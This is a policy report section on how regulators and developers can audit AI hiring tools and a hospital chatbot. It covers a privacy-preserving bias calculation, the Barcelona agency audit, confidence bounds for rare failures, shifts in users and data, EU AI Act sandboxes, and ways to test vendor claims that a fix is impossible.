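1. After the hiring decision, the applicant visits a page run by an independent third party, such as a research centre, and may state their group.
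2. The third party's software turns the answer into a number and splits it into two shares that add up to that number. One share goes to the employer and the other stays with the third party. The software deletes the original answer.
3. If the applicant declines, the software splits a dummy value instead, so the employer can't tell who answered.
4. The employer and the third party put their shares into an encrypted calculation that reveals only the results for whole groups.

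Here is a simplified example with four applicants, in which 1 stands for a woman and 0 for a man:

| Applicant | Hidden answer | Employer's share | Third party's share | Recommended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 58 | −57 | Yes |
| B | 0 | −23 | 23 | Yes |
| C | 1 | 12 | −11 | No |
| D | 1 | 90 | −89 | Yes |

For the three recommended applicants, the employer's shares add up to 125 and the third party's to −123. The sum is 2, so the tool recommended two women. For all four applicants, the totals are 137 and −134, which sum to 3, so three applicants were women. The women's selection rate is therefore two in three, and neither party has seen any applicant's answer. The real protocol handles several groups at once and uses encrypted comparisons to exclude the dummy values.

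The example has too few applicants to protect anyone's privacy. An employer who learns that three applicants were women, and that two of them were recommended, can work out that C is a woman. The encryption hides the applicants' answers, but the result can still reveal them, so nobody should see rates for very small groups.

InfoJobs ran the calculation on about 1.8 million applications from the first half of 2024, and it took 46 minutes. In separate trials on invented data, the results matched an ordinary calculation almost exactly. One data scientist built the system in about five months, with help from colleagues. Given these results, a large platform can't credibly claim that such monitoring is too slow or inaccurate.

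In the trial, InfoJobs acted as the third party and used only age and gender, which its users had already volunteered, so the trial did not show that applicants would tell a third party their ethnicity. If people from a minority are less willing to answer, the rates may be wrong, and nobody can detect the error from the answers alone. The team also struggled to choose thresholds that would fit both the law and the kind of job, so it treats a poor figure as a reason to investigate, not as a finding of discrimination. No oversight body took part, and the paper leaves open who could serve as the third party.

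The method also assumes that both parties are "honest but curious", meaning that they follow the procedure and don't combine their shares, but may try to learn what they can from the data they see. This assumption suits the purpose of keeping personal data private, but encryption can't establish whether a number was true when somebody entered it. An employer who enters false hiring decisions will get a false rate, even though the calculation is correct. Burnat and Davidson add that the protocol covers a single round, whereas an employer under repeated review can adapt its reports over time. The oversight body would therefore have to check a sample of the entries, as it would with a vendor's own log.

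### Missing records that look like technical limits

The audit of Barcelona's public employment agency shows how a shortage of records can be mistaken for a limit of the technology. Galdón-Clavell followed candidates through seven stages, from the employer's vacancy notice to the employer's choice. Men and women fared about equally overall, but women reached shortlists for full-time jobs at 0.76 times the men's rate, compared with 1.03 times for part-time jobs.

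The cause might be the mix of candidates, the commercial search platform or the judgment of the agency's staff, and the audit could not separate them. Much of this uncertainty could have been avoided if the agency had recorded which search words its staff chose, whether they used the platform's filters for sex and age, and why they left a candidate out. It could start doing so without any new technology. It can also make access to the platform's matching method, or to test results, a condition of its next contract, as Galdón-Clavell recommends.

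Better records alone would not prove what caused the gap, so the agency, its supplier and an auditor could also repeat a sample of past searches with one filter or search word changed, and compare who appears. If they still couldn't explain the gap, the agency would have a much stronger case that it had reached a real limit of the technology.

### Rare failures

Suppose that a hospital's chatbot must pass every urgent message to a nurse. The developer and the regulator send it 3,000 urgent test messages, and it passes on all of them. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the highest failure rate that the tests leave open at the usual 95% confidence:

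| Clean tests | Highest failure rate left open | Missed messages per 100,000 urgent ones at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | About 1 in 100 | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | About 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| 30,000 | About 1 in 10,000 | 10 |

A chatbot that misses one urgent message in 1,000 would still pass all 3,000 tests about 5% of the time. If the developer could repeat all 3,000 tests ten times and report only a clean run, it would have about a 40% chance of getting one. The regulator therefore needs to count every run. Even one failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so the two sides would need about 4,700 tests to support the same claim of one in 1,000.

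The formula requires independent tests. If the 3,000 messages are 30 scenarios reworded 100 times each, and rewording rarely changes the outcome, the evidence is closer to that from 30 tests, and the failure rate could still be one in ten. The messages must also resemble those that patients send. The hospital can supply real messages with the names removed, and the regulator can draw the sample and keep it from the developer. Engineers should also search deliberately for messages that make the chatbot fail. This finds faults faster than random testing, but the share of these messages that cause failures is a poor estimate of how often patients will encounter one.

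### When the users, the data or the model change

A failure rate holds only for the kind of use that the testers sampled. Suppose the chatbot misses 5% of urgent messages in Catalan and none in Spanish, and 1% of urgent messages are in Catalan. The overall failure rate is one in 2,000 urgent messages, and 3,000 random tests would find no failures about 22% of the time. If the hospital then opens a clinic where more patients write in Catalan, and the Catalan share of urgent messages rises to 20%, the failure rate rises to one in 100 even though the chatbot has not changed.

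The Barcelona records show a similar shift in practice. Between 2017 and 2022, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points to less than 1.3. Part of this narrowing came from a fall in the overall rate from about 18% to 9%, which would have halved the gap even if women's relative chances had stayed the same. But assuming equal numbers of men and women, the ratio of women's rate to men's also rose, from about 0.69 to about 0.87. An auditor who applied a threshold of 0.8 would have failed the agency in 2017 and passed it in 2022, although there is no record of anybody retraining the software or trying to close the gap.

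Modern hiring systems also combine parts from several companies. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) gives the example of a program that extracts facts from CVs. The program may show no bias on its own but contribute to discrimination when an employer combines it with a particular ranking program and cutoff. Each supplier can update its part at any time, and the rules rarely specify which updates require a new audit.

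Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that even with full cooperation, no single company can see enough to audit the whole system. That is a good reason not to rely on separate certificates from each supplier, but it doesn't rule out a joint test, in which the companies send the same applications through the complete chain and an auditor compares the final decisions. They can then replace one part at a time to find where a disparity begins.

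### Regulatory sandboxes

The EU AI Act provides a legal setting for such work in regulatory sandboxes, where a developer tests a system under an authority's supervision for a limited time, normally before selling it. The two sides agree on a plan beforehand, and afterwards the authority writes an exit report on what they did and learned, which the developer can use as evidence of compliance. Developers who follow the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith don't face fines under the Act for breaches during the test, but they remain liable for harm to other people.

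The 2024 Act required each member state to have at least one sandbox in operation by 2 August 2026, and the 2026 amendments moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. The duties for hiring tools begin four months later, in December 2027, so developers in countries whose sandboxes open late may have little time to find out which requirements their systems can't meet.

Sandboxes suit joint work on a system's limits because a developer can admit a weakness without risking a fine. But the authority can publish the exit report only if the developer agrees, so a developer could learn its system's limits and not tell customers. An authority could ask applicants to agree to a public summary before accepting them into the sandbox.

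### What a stated limit should change

A limit is of little use in an appendix that nobody acts on. Once the developer and the oversight body agree on one, the body should decide whether to change the standard, the permitted use or the date of the next review. The entries below are suggestions based on the examples in this section:

| Limit | Standard | Permitted use | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|
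| 3,000 clean tests leave open a failure rate of one in 1,000 | Replace "never misses an urgent message" with a maximum rate and a confidence level | A nurse also reads the messages that the chatbot treats as routine | When staff have checked 30,000 urgent messages from real use |
| The model passed only on a reference group | Require impact ratios for each position | Recruiters also read a random sample of rejected applications | When enough people have applied to give a useful interval |
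| The tests included few messages in Catalan | Set a separate maximum rate for each language | Messages in Catalan go straight to a nurse | Before the hospital opens the new clinic |
| The supplier won't explain its search platform | No change, because this is a choice and not a technical limit | No new contracts until the supplier provides test results | When the current contract ends |

In the first three rows, the developer can keep selling the product, but people do the part of the work that the tests don't support. This is usually better than lowering the standard, because patients and applicants keep the same protection. It also gives the developer a reason to collect better evidence, which would reduce the need for costly human checks.

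### When a developer says it can't be done

Developers know more about their systems than regulators do, and joint work gives them many chances to claim that something inconvenient is impossible. Regulators who work closely with a company's engineers also risk capture. This is a strong reason to have someone other than the people who run the joint tests decide the standard. It is not a reason to avoid the tests, because without them the regulator would have to either believe the developer or ignore it.

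A vendor that claims its technology has reached a limit has to state that limit specifically enough to be tested. "Fairness is difficult" is too vague. The vendor might instead state in writing that no version of its tool can raise the impact ratio from 0.75 to 0.8 without losing more than two percentage points of accuracy. The vendor, the oversight body and an outside team could then each try to build a version that does, using the same training data. The oversight body would judge the results on applications it had kept back.

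One success would refute the claim, just as the BMW that met its emissions targets showed that diesel technology could. Failure is weaker evidence, and its value depends on how hard people tried. Wilson and colleagues trained alternative pymetrics models and found none that was fairer or more accurate than the original. But they varied only the treatment of missing game data, so a different kind of model might have done better. Bommasani and colleagues could not say whether a less discriminatory version existed, because they hadn't seen how the company developed its models. The oversight body could improve the test by offering a prize to any team that succeeds, since the vendor's own engineers have little reason to prove their employer wrong.

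If the obstacle is cost, the developer should give a figure. Five months of one data scientist's time is a lot for a small firm but very little for a platform with millions of users, and a regulator can openly take that into account. Any exemption should also have an end date, because AI methods improve quickly and a limitation that was real in 2024 may no longer exist by 2026. To renew the exemption, the developer would have to repeat the test with current methods.
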